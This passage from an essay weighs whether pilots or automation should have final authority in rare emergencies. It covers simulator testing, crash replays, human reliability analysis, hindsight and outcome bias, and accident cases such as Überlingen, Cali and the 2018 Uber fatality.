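An advocate for pilots could classify the Hudson landing as a failure of both engines, to show what crews can do in extreme events. An advocate for automation could classify it as a bird strike and point to all the other bird strikes that a computer might have handled. Agreeing on the classes before anyone knows the results prevents this cherry-picking, but the agreed class may still be the wrong one.

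### Simulators and replays

If real emergencies are too few, engineers can use a simulator to give a crew and a computer the same failure in the same weather, which never happens on real flights. Butler and Finelli's conclusion was about software that runs constantly, but their calculations also point to an advantage of rare emergencies. A flight control program may make ten decisions a second, so each one has to be almost perfect. An emergency system that acts only once a month on average can be less reliable each time and still meet the same standard per flight hour.

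Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to see such a system's first failure after 16 days of testing, compared with more than a million years for the flight control program. They warned that each test of a system with so few inputs usually takes much longer. If each test were a simulated 20-minute flight, the 16 days would become about 520 years. But 1,000 computers could run those tests in around six months, so the amount of testing is no longer the main obstacle.

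Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that once tests are easy to run, the doubt shifts to whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. A million simulated approaches with the wrong model of icing would produce a very precise estimate, but it would not measure safety in real ice. The zero-failure rule cannot detect this problem, because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the emergencies to come.

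People are harder to test in large numbers. A crew can be surprised by a particular failure only once, so distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from a 95 per cent one would take about 435 fresh crews. The simulator studies of airline pilots described earlier used between 10 and 26 pilots each. They could detect large effects, such as the benefit of varied practice, but not the modest differences that may decide the choice between person and automation. Engineers can therefore know far more about how a computer performs in simulated emergencies than about how a crew does.

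Replays start from real accidents instead of imagined ones. Waymo (2023) cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes among its evidence of safety. For a study published in 2021, the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had caused the crash, it avoided every collision. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent of the collisions and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining cases, another vehicle had hit the car from behind.

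These results are impressive, but such a study includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. Imagine 1,000 dangerous moments on the road, in which people avoid a crash 900 times and crash 100 times. In a replay of the 100 crashes, the software avoids 90. If it would also have crashed in 90 of the 900 moments that people handled safely, it would have 100 crashes in all, as many as the people. A fair comparison also needs data on near misses, which police do not write reports on.

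The drivers in fatal crashes are also a poor standard, since many were drunk, speeding or distracted. In 2022 Waymo compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of reconstructed collisions and the software 75 per cent, a much smaller gap than in a comparison with the people who had actually crashed. Few real drivers are as attentive as the model, so it is a demanding standard for everyday traffic, but it is fairer for a trained crew already dealing with an emergency.

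A replay also depends on assumptions about what would have happened next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. Later events usually show whether the monitor was right to let a manoeuvre go ahead. But if it brakes and nothing bad happens, the outcome alone doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what the car and everyone around it would otherwise have done, so the answer depends on their model.

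One practical method is to run the automation without giving it control and record what it would have done. A person stays in charge, so the software cannot alter the outcome, though the person may. This works well for measuring false activations, because uneventful hours are plentiful. Three million of them without an unwanted command would show that the rate was below about one in a million hours. Missed emergencies are still hard to measure, because so few emergencies occur.

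The expected-value criterion requires both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, but poor records may not distinguish false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad's monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. Suppose that only 100 of those decisions involved a real danger, so that the miss rate is 2 per cent. If the log recorded four failures but not their type, the miss rate could be anything from zero to 4 per cent, although the monitor was right 99.992 per cent of the time in every case. Salako and Muhammad found that even assumptions that look cautious about such incomplete records can make software seem safer than it is.

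### Predicting operators' errors

Engineers who cannot test enough crews can try to calculate how often they will fail. Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that people will make a mistake, or recover from one, as part of the risk of a whole plant or aircraft. In one of the best-known methods, called THERP, an analyst divides a task into small steps, looks up an error rate for each and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The method also allows for people who notice their own mistakes:

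chance of an uncorrected error = chance of the error × chance of misreading the sign that something is wrong

If an operator presses the wrong button once in 100 attempts and misses the resulting signal one time in ten, an uncorrected error occurs once in 1,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the signal reveals the error. At Three Mile Island, the valve indicator could not reveal the failure, so operators relying on it were almost certain to miss it.

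Three years before that accident, the engineer Jens Rasmussen had explained why such calculations break down in emergencies. In *Notes on Human Factors Problems in Process Plant Reliability and Safety Prediction* (Rasmussen and Taylor, 1976), he pointed out that a pump does the job its designer gave it, but a person learns from experience and may quietly redefine the job. His example is a power station operator told to disconnect the load if a meter shows the frequency falling below 58 cycles per second, to save the generator. Because the operator has only ever seen such low readings when the meter was faulty, recalibrating it becomes the reasonable response, until the day a low reading is true. Rasmussen reports that a generator was lost this way during the great American power cut of 1965.

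An analyst who did not know about the change would predict a low error rate for the operator, since reading a meter and opening a switch are both easy. The operator might do both perfectly in every drill and still fail in the emergency. The prediction would be wrong every time the situation arose, so averaging over more operators would not correct it.

Rasmussen's other objection was that the error rates came from frequent tasks. People perform a frequent task almost automatically, but have to think their way through the same task when it comes up once in ten years. He argued that failure rates for frequent tasks have "no relation" to those for rare ones, and that adjusting them for stress does not help. He concluded that analysts could predict human reliability only for familiar tasks that people kept practising.

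An international study at Halden in Norway tested such predictions in the late 2000s. Teams of analysts used different methods to estimate how likely nuclear operators were to fail at particular steps in simulated accidents. Fourteen licensed crews then worked through the accidents in a control room simulator. The analysts' estimates for the same step often varied widely, and no method was accurate throughout. The comparison was more useful for showing which steps crews found difficult, and why, than for checking the estimated failure rates. Even if all 14 crews succeed at a step, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent, so the study could not distinguish a prediction of one failure in 100 from one in 10,000.

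Feary and Roth want analysts to put more effort into searching for combinations of faults that would confuse a crew, such as a lost sensor together with a procedure that no longer applies. Designers can learn from such a search what to fix, but not how often the crew will cope.

Rasmussen drew a different lesson, which favours automation. Many industrial accidents begin when energy or material builds up in the wrong place. An automatic system can monitor the temperature or pressure and shut the plant down when it gets too high, whatever the cause. Engineers can measure how reliable this simple system is, and so put an upper limit on the chance of this whole group of accidents without predicting what the operators will do.

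This partly answers Billings's argument that designers cannot foresee every event, because a shutdown system can respond to rising pressure whatever the cause. But Rasmussen's method works only if the plant has a safe state that the system can reach without creating new dangers. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent to shutting down a reactor, and even a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, as Fukushima showed.

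### Who has to prove it

When nobody can measure either party well enough, the decision depends on which one has to be proved better. In a hypothetical simulator trial, crews succeed in 15 of 20 emergencies and the automation succeeds in 19 of another 20. The automation did better, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Given these results, the crew stays in charge if automation must be proved better before it takes over, but the automation stays in charge if people must be proved better before they may overrule it.

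Most safety regulation puts the burden of proof on the new system, as EASA did with single-pilot flying. One good reason is that the existing arrangement at least has a known overall accident rate. Another is that a confused captain endangers only one aircraft, while a software flaw is present in every copy. The fault in the flight control computers on Qantas Flight 72 was also in the rest of the fleet.

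The first reason is weak for rare emergencies, though. The accident rate of human crews comes almost entirely from routine flying and familiar failures, so crews are nearly as untested in rare emergencies as the automation that would replace them, and they keep their authority because they already have it. People also die during the wait for proof, such as the Navy pilots who might have survived if an automatic system had pulled them up.

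Putting the burden of proof on people instead, because automation is easier to measure, would as a general rule favour whatever is convenient to test. Automation may have an excellent record in a million simulated emergencies because its designers thought of all of them, but that record leaves out the emergencies nobody simulated, where people may be most useful. Rasmussen's argument for automatic protection leans towards putting the burden on people, and it is convincing for a shutdown system with a simple job.

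A third possibility is to presume neither side is better and choose the one with the better estimated performance, weighing missed emergencies against false activations. In the imaginary trial, that would be the automation. This approach makes the best use of weak evidence and suits easily reversed decisions. But it can put an inferior system in charge after a few lucky results, and correcting that mistake would be slow if it meant replacing equipment in thousands of aircraft.

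Littlewood and Strigini say that society can use a system with limited confidence that it meets its safety requirement, or decide not to use it. Society can also set a lower requirement, at least for the system's early years, and admit that this is a political decision about acceptable risk. They object only to regulators asking for a number that nobody can demonstrate and then treating other evidence as if it showed that the system had met that number.

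Introducing an automated system gradually exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on driverless cars, in which a small fleet has to operate safely before a larger one may follow. This approach is better at catching frequent faults than rare ones, though, because a small fleet meets even fewer emergencies than a large one.

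The burden of proof should be lighter where the alternative is known to be bad, which is why regulators could accept a lower standard for Autoland. That reasoning does not apply to the two conscious pilots in icy cloud over Colorado. They had the choice because the law had already given it to them, although no one had shown that they would choose well.

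## What an accident investigation can and cannot settle

Nobody can measure beforehand how well a crew or a computer will handle a rare emergency, so people often look for the answer in the investigation that follows a serious accident. Investigators retrieve the recorders, test the wreckage and interview survivors, and within a year or two they can usually explain what happened. They can often also tell whether the person or the automation was right, but it is much harder to work out from this who should have been in charge.

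### What only becomes known afterwards

A person and an automatic system usually disagree because something important is uncertain, and most of that uncertainty has gone by the time investigators report. Investigators know what the emergency was, which information was reliable, and how the decision turned out. The co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a confusing set of readings and alarms, but the BEA later used recorded data to trace the trouble to ice in the airspeed probes. The crew of the Lion Air 737 MAX had no easy way to tell which of their two angle-of-attack sensors was wrong.

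Finding out afterwards who was right does not settle who should have had final authority. Nobody can follow a rule that gives authority to whoever is right during an emergency, because it requires knowing who that is. A usable rule has to cover every case that looks the same at the time.

Suppose 100 crews get the same alarm in situations that none of them could tell apart. In 90 cases the alarm is real and ignoring it will cause a crash, while in the other ten it is false and obeying it will cause one. If all 100 crews obey, ten aircraft will crash. Investigators will correctly report that each of the ten would have survived if its crew had ignored the alarm. Someone who reads only those ten reports may want crews to ignore such alarms more often, but if all 100 had done so, 90 aircraft would have crashed.

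An investigation can improve the rule if it finds a sign, such as a second sensor that disagreed, that the crews could have seen in time and that distinguished the ten false alarms from the 90 real ones. Without such a sign, the ten reports describe bad outcomes that come with following a good rule.

### How much one case shows

A single outcome does carry some information about a system's success rate. Suppose that an emergency system succeeds either 95 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Imagine 100 systems of each kind, each facing one emergency:

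| | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 systems with a 95 per cent success rate | 95 | 5 |
| 100 systems with an 80 per cent success rate | 80 | 20 |
| Share that are the better kind | 95 of 175, or 54 per cent | 5 of 25, or 20 per cent |

Starting from 50 per cent, one success therefore raises the chance that a system is the better kind to only 54 per cent, while one failure lowers it to 20 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 18 successes in a row, and one failure cancels out about eight successes.

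A failure is stronger evidence than a success here because both kinds of system usually succeed. But one success can be strong evidence when it would be unlikely without a working system. If a flight with no working pilot had a 95 per cent chance of landing safely with a working Autoland and a 5 per cent chance without one, one safe landing would raise the odds that Autoland worked from even to 19 to 1. The King Air's landing was good evidence of this kind that Autoland works.

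A failure shows that whichever was in charge, the crew or the automation, did badly, but it doesn't show that the other would have done better, since there are some emergencies neither can handle. An aircraft that crashes under automated control after losing all its instruments might also have crashed with the crew flying.

But these calculations count an accident only as one event, while a good investigation finds out how the failure happened. Once the ATSB had found the software flaw behind the dives on Qantas Flight 72, engineers could tell that other aircraft had it too without waiting for a second accident. Investigating one accident can therefore settle how a system works, even when it provides very little evidence of how often the system fails.

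### The collision over Überlingen

The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002 is a clear example of an accident that led to a general rule about authority. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the crew of a Tupolev-154 airliner to descend. They did so while the crew of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, following their collision-avoidance system (TCAS), also descended. All 71 people aboard both aircraft died.

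Sheridan and Nadler describe many other things that had gone wrong. The controller was working alone and watching two radar screens. The main radar system was out of service for maintenance. German controllers saw the two aircraft converging and tried to telephone Zurich, but the line was not working. TCAS gave its advice only to the pilots, so the controller did not know that it had advised the Tupolev's crew to climb.

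Each instruction was reasonable on its own. The controller's might have separated the aircraft if the 757 had stayed level, and the advice from TCAS would have separated them if the Tupolev had climbed. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified this in its procedures in November 2003.

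Investigators did not need a long series of collisions to justify the rule that crews should follow TCAS over the controller, because TCAS coordinates its advice to the two aircraft and that advice works only if both crews follow it. A rule that crews should always obey the controller would also have prevented contradictory manoeuvres. The reason to prefer TCAS is that it tracks the other aircraft directly and coordinates with it in seconds, while a controller has to notice the conflict, decide and speak to each crew in turn.

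The rule is also narrow. It settles which of two instructions a crew should follow when it cannot check either in time. It does not show that automation should overrule pilots in general.

An earlier near miss could have taught aviation this lesson without a collision. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets came very close over Japan after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend, although TCAS had advised it to climb, while the other crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft missed each other, but a sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators had not yet published their final report when the same conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS led to a collision over Germany that killed 71 people.

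In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that organisations with little experience of an event can learn more from it by examining it in greater detail and from several points of view. Organisations can also study near misses and work through events that might have happened. But a near miss supports two opposite lessons, because it shows both that disaster came close and that something prevented it. An airline official could have read the Japanese incident as proof either that the rules were dangerously unclear or that pilots can see and avoid each other at the last moment. Overlooking the first lesson did harm, which overlooking the second would not have done.

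### Judging a decision when the ending is known

Investigators have to judge what a crew should have realised, and knowing what happened makes this harder. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this bias with Israeli students.

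In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Others did the same after reading an extra sentence that said one of the outcomes had really happened. Different groups were given different outcomes, so most of them were false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

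The ending also changed which facts students considered important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An accident investigator faces the same difficulty when many alarms went off in a cockpit, because the one that mattered stands out only after the crash.

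In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, which was not significantly better than before. In the third, 94 students had to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered. This task is close to an investigator's job, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

On average, hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. Suppose a crew has good reason to put the chance of a danger at 10 per cent, and an emergency manoeuvre is justified only above 15 per cent. The crew is right not to act. If the danger turns out to be real, a reviewer affected as the students were will put the chance at about 18 per cent and conclude that the crew should have acted.

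Fischhoff also found a larger effect for outcomes that had seemed less likely, which suggests that judgements about rare emergencies may be especially vulnerable to hindsight bias. But even the least likely outcome in his experiments had an average estimate of 6 per cent, so applying the finding to rarer events is an extrapolation. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a record of replications, lists one successful replication, by Chen and others in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, including one by Seda and others in 2025. The bias may therefore be smaller or less consistent than Fischhoff originally found.

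People can also know exactly how risky a decision was and still judge it by its result, which is called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), participants received all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probabilities. In one case, a physician decided that a 55-year-old man with heart pain should have an operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

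Across all the matched cases in that experiment, the good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants and a different design, and found the same bias.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would give a classmate the authority to choose between two decks of cards for them. The student and the classmate would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate chose the unknown deck first, then switched to the even one, and won both times. This made 13 students more willing to let the classmate decide and one less willing. When the classmate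 made the same choices but lost both times, three students became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The students had this backwards. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch, so the classmate who lost made the better second choice. People may be making the same mistake, with far more at stake, when they decide after a famous success or crash whether pilots or computers should have more authority.

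Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is useful evidence when nobody knows what the decision maker knew, which is often true after a crash with no survivors. Outcomes also help in estimating the success rate of a system that will face similar emergencies again, as in the calculation above. But an investigator who knows the odds at the time, and has established that the crew took a sensible risk, should not change that verdict because the outcome was bad.

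### The flights nobody investigates

Baron and Hershey also remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. An averted accident often leaves no record. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a problem from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour belonged where those aircraft had no holes, because the aircraft hit in those places had not come back.

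The cases missing from aviation records are the successes. Holbrook and colleagues found that reporting systems concentrate on errors, and that pilots and controllers seldom report their own good work because they regard it as part of the job. If accident files contain nearly all of people's failures and almost none of their successes, they will make human judgement look worse than it is. They will also make automation look worse than it is when it prevents trouble without anyone noticing.

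Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, tried to show how large the gap might be. The estimate, which Holbrook calls a thought experiment, has four steps:

1. Jets made about 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, and 388 of those flights had accidents.
2. Studies implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, which would make about 310 of the 388.
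3. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, which would be about 48.8 million flights.
4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives roughly 157,000 flights on which pilots managed a malfunction for every accident involving human error.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, used the result in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) to argue that pilots "cause safety every day". The president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University repeated it in an Aviation Week opinion article, *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*.

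The weakest assumption is that every managed malfunction was a save, and so would otherwise have ended in an accident. Holbrook's figures do not show how often that was so, and the ratio depends almost entirely on it:

| Share of managed malfunctions that would otherwise have caused an accident | Saves by pilots | Saves for each accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
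| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

Only the first row comes from Holbrook. The true share is surely well below 100 per cent, since Holbrook and colleagues write that crews recover from most of these malfunctions "seamlessly". But even if the share is only one in 1,000, pilots still prevent far more accidents than their errors help to cause.

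The ratio also counts even harmless malfunctions that pilots handled, but counts human errors only if an accident followed, so it leaves out the many errors that pilots or the automation catch. The 20 per cent figure has limits too, because Holbrook and colleagues applied it to every jet in the world. They took it from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of the FAA and the industry, which drew on reports by observers who sat in on ordinary flights.

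The estimate has a more basic problem when applied to rare emergencies, because something that happens on one flight in five is routine and crews get plenty of practice at it. The estimate is good evidence against the view that pilots only make mistakes, but it hardly helps in deciding who should have final authority in an event that most pilots will never meet. It also does not compare pilots with the alternative, automation, which might have handled some of the same malfunctions.

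Researchers are trying to find saves instead of estimating them. In one NASA analysis of 1,000 flights, half of the aircraft were flying too fast as they came down through 1,000 feet. The researchers used an algorithm to find which earlier conditions usually led to this. They then looked for flights that showed the same warning signs but slowed down in time, and examined what those pilots had done. Some had reset the target speed early, and others had slowed their descent. This is a much better way to identify a save, because the other flights show what usually follows the warning signs. But it took 500 examples of the problem, and rare emergencies do not happen often enough to supply that many.

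Collections of accidents have the same gap. Sheridan and Nadler's review, which covers 37 cases according to its abstract and 38 according to its text, attributes some disasters to switching automation off and others to leaving it on.

Two of its cases show the danger of leaving the autopilot on. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outermost right engine near the end of a long flight. The autopilot kept the wings level by steering increasingly hard to the left, which hid the problem from the tired crew until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell, and the pilot regained control at 9,500 feet. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the cable from a satellite navigation antenna frayed, and the autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without allowing for wind and tide. The officers kept trusting the display, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket.

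Such a collection cannot show which choice is safer, because it leaves out the emergencies that ended without an accident. Suppose crews switched the automation off in 2,000 emergencies and had 20 accidents, and left it on in 500 and had ten. Leaving it on was twice as dangerous, with an accident rate of 2 per cent against 1 per cent. But investigators with files only on the accidents would see twice as many with the automation off. The collection is also not a fair sample of emergencies, because Sheridan and Nadler chose their cases to illustrate bad design and included a confusing ballot paper and a video recorder's remote control.

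### The road not taken

Even a complete record would contain only what happened. To decide whether a crew chose well, investigators also want to know what would have happened if the crew had made the other choice, which they can only estimate.

The NTSB tried to do this after the Hudson River landing of 2009. Pilots in a simulator started from just before the geese struck and tried to glide to a runway at LaGuardia or at Teterboro, in New Jersey. Eight of the 15 usable runs ended in a successful landing, and in all eight the pilot had turned towards the airport immediately. Taken alone, this suggests that the captain had about an even chance of landing on a runway.

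But the simulator pilots knew what would happen and what they were supposed to do. The real crew had to recognise that both engines had failed, try to restart them and consider where to go. Only one run allowed for this, by having the pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back, and the landing failed. The NTSB concluded that the immediate turns did not reflect real conditions, and it supported the captain's decision to use the river.

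An airliner without thrust loses height every second and cannot get it back, so a long delay must have made the runways harder to reach. This makes the one delayed run stronger evidence than it would be if its result were a matter of luck. How long a reasonable crew would have taken remains uncertain, and a delay of 10 or 15 seconds might have given a different result.

The right delay also depends on whether a pilot or a computer is in charge. Supporters of automation can reasonably argue that a computer would have recognised the loss of thrust and worked out the glide almost at once, so the immediate turns are the fair test for it. But pilots who turned immediately reached the runway in only 8 out of 15 runs. If a failed attempt at either option would have killed everyone aboard, the river was the better choice as long as its chance of success was above about 53 per cent. An aircraft that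 fell short of LaGuardia could also have killed people on the ground, so the river would have been worth choosing at somewhat lower odds.

Nobody knows the odds of landing safely on the river either. The one real attempt succeeded, but it was made in daylight and on calm water, with ferries close by. The captain's decision to land there was sound because an attempt to reach a runway might have failed over the city, and it would have been just as sound if the aircraft had broken up on the water.

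Simulating an alternative can change people's opinion of the person who rejected it, as well as their estimate of what would have happened. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated choices between gambles after learning what the rejected gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, ratings were five points higher when the rejected gamble would have turned out badly. This should not have affected the ratings, because the decision makers could not have known it. An investigator who sets the simulated delay to zero makes the captain's alternative look good, and one who sets it to 35 seconds makes it look hopeless. Either assumption may change people's opinion of a decision that the captain made without seeing any simulation.

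### Where the explanation stops

Investigators can agree on every fact and still disagree about the cause. Near Cali in 1995, the captain of a Boeing 757 requested an approach that used a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Sheridan and Nadler list seven explanations of the mistake, taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. One is that the captain did not have the other pilot check the entry. Others are that the printed chart used "R" for Rozo while the computer required the full name, that the computer did not make clear that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, that the airline had not trained its pilots to expect duplicate codes, and that no international standard covered navigation databases.

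All seven can be true at once, and they suggest different remedies. An investigator who stops at the unchecked entry will want tighter control of pilots, while one who goes on to the list of beacons will want better automation. The recorders' data cannot show where an investigator should stop.

Elish argues that public explanations of accidents tend to focus on the people closest to them and leave out other causes. Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running even though the filters that clogged that morning had been causing problems for weeks.

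The presidential commission found many of these wider faults. It concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. That is probably true, but the accident could also have been minor if the valve had not stuck or the missing display had been there. When an accident has several necessary causes, removing any one of them would have kept it minor, so showing that people could have prevented it does not show that they were the main cause.

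This affects the argument over authority because people add up such verdicts. Holbrook cites a 2016 paper in which Uber, then planning a network of flying taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatal crashes and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. But a count of accidents blamed on pilots depends partly on where investigators stopped looking for causes, and it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

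In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.
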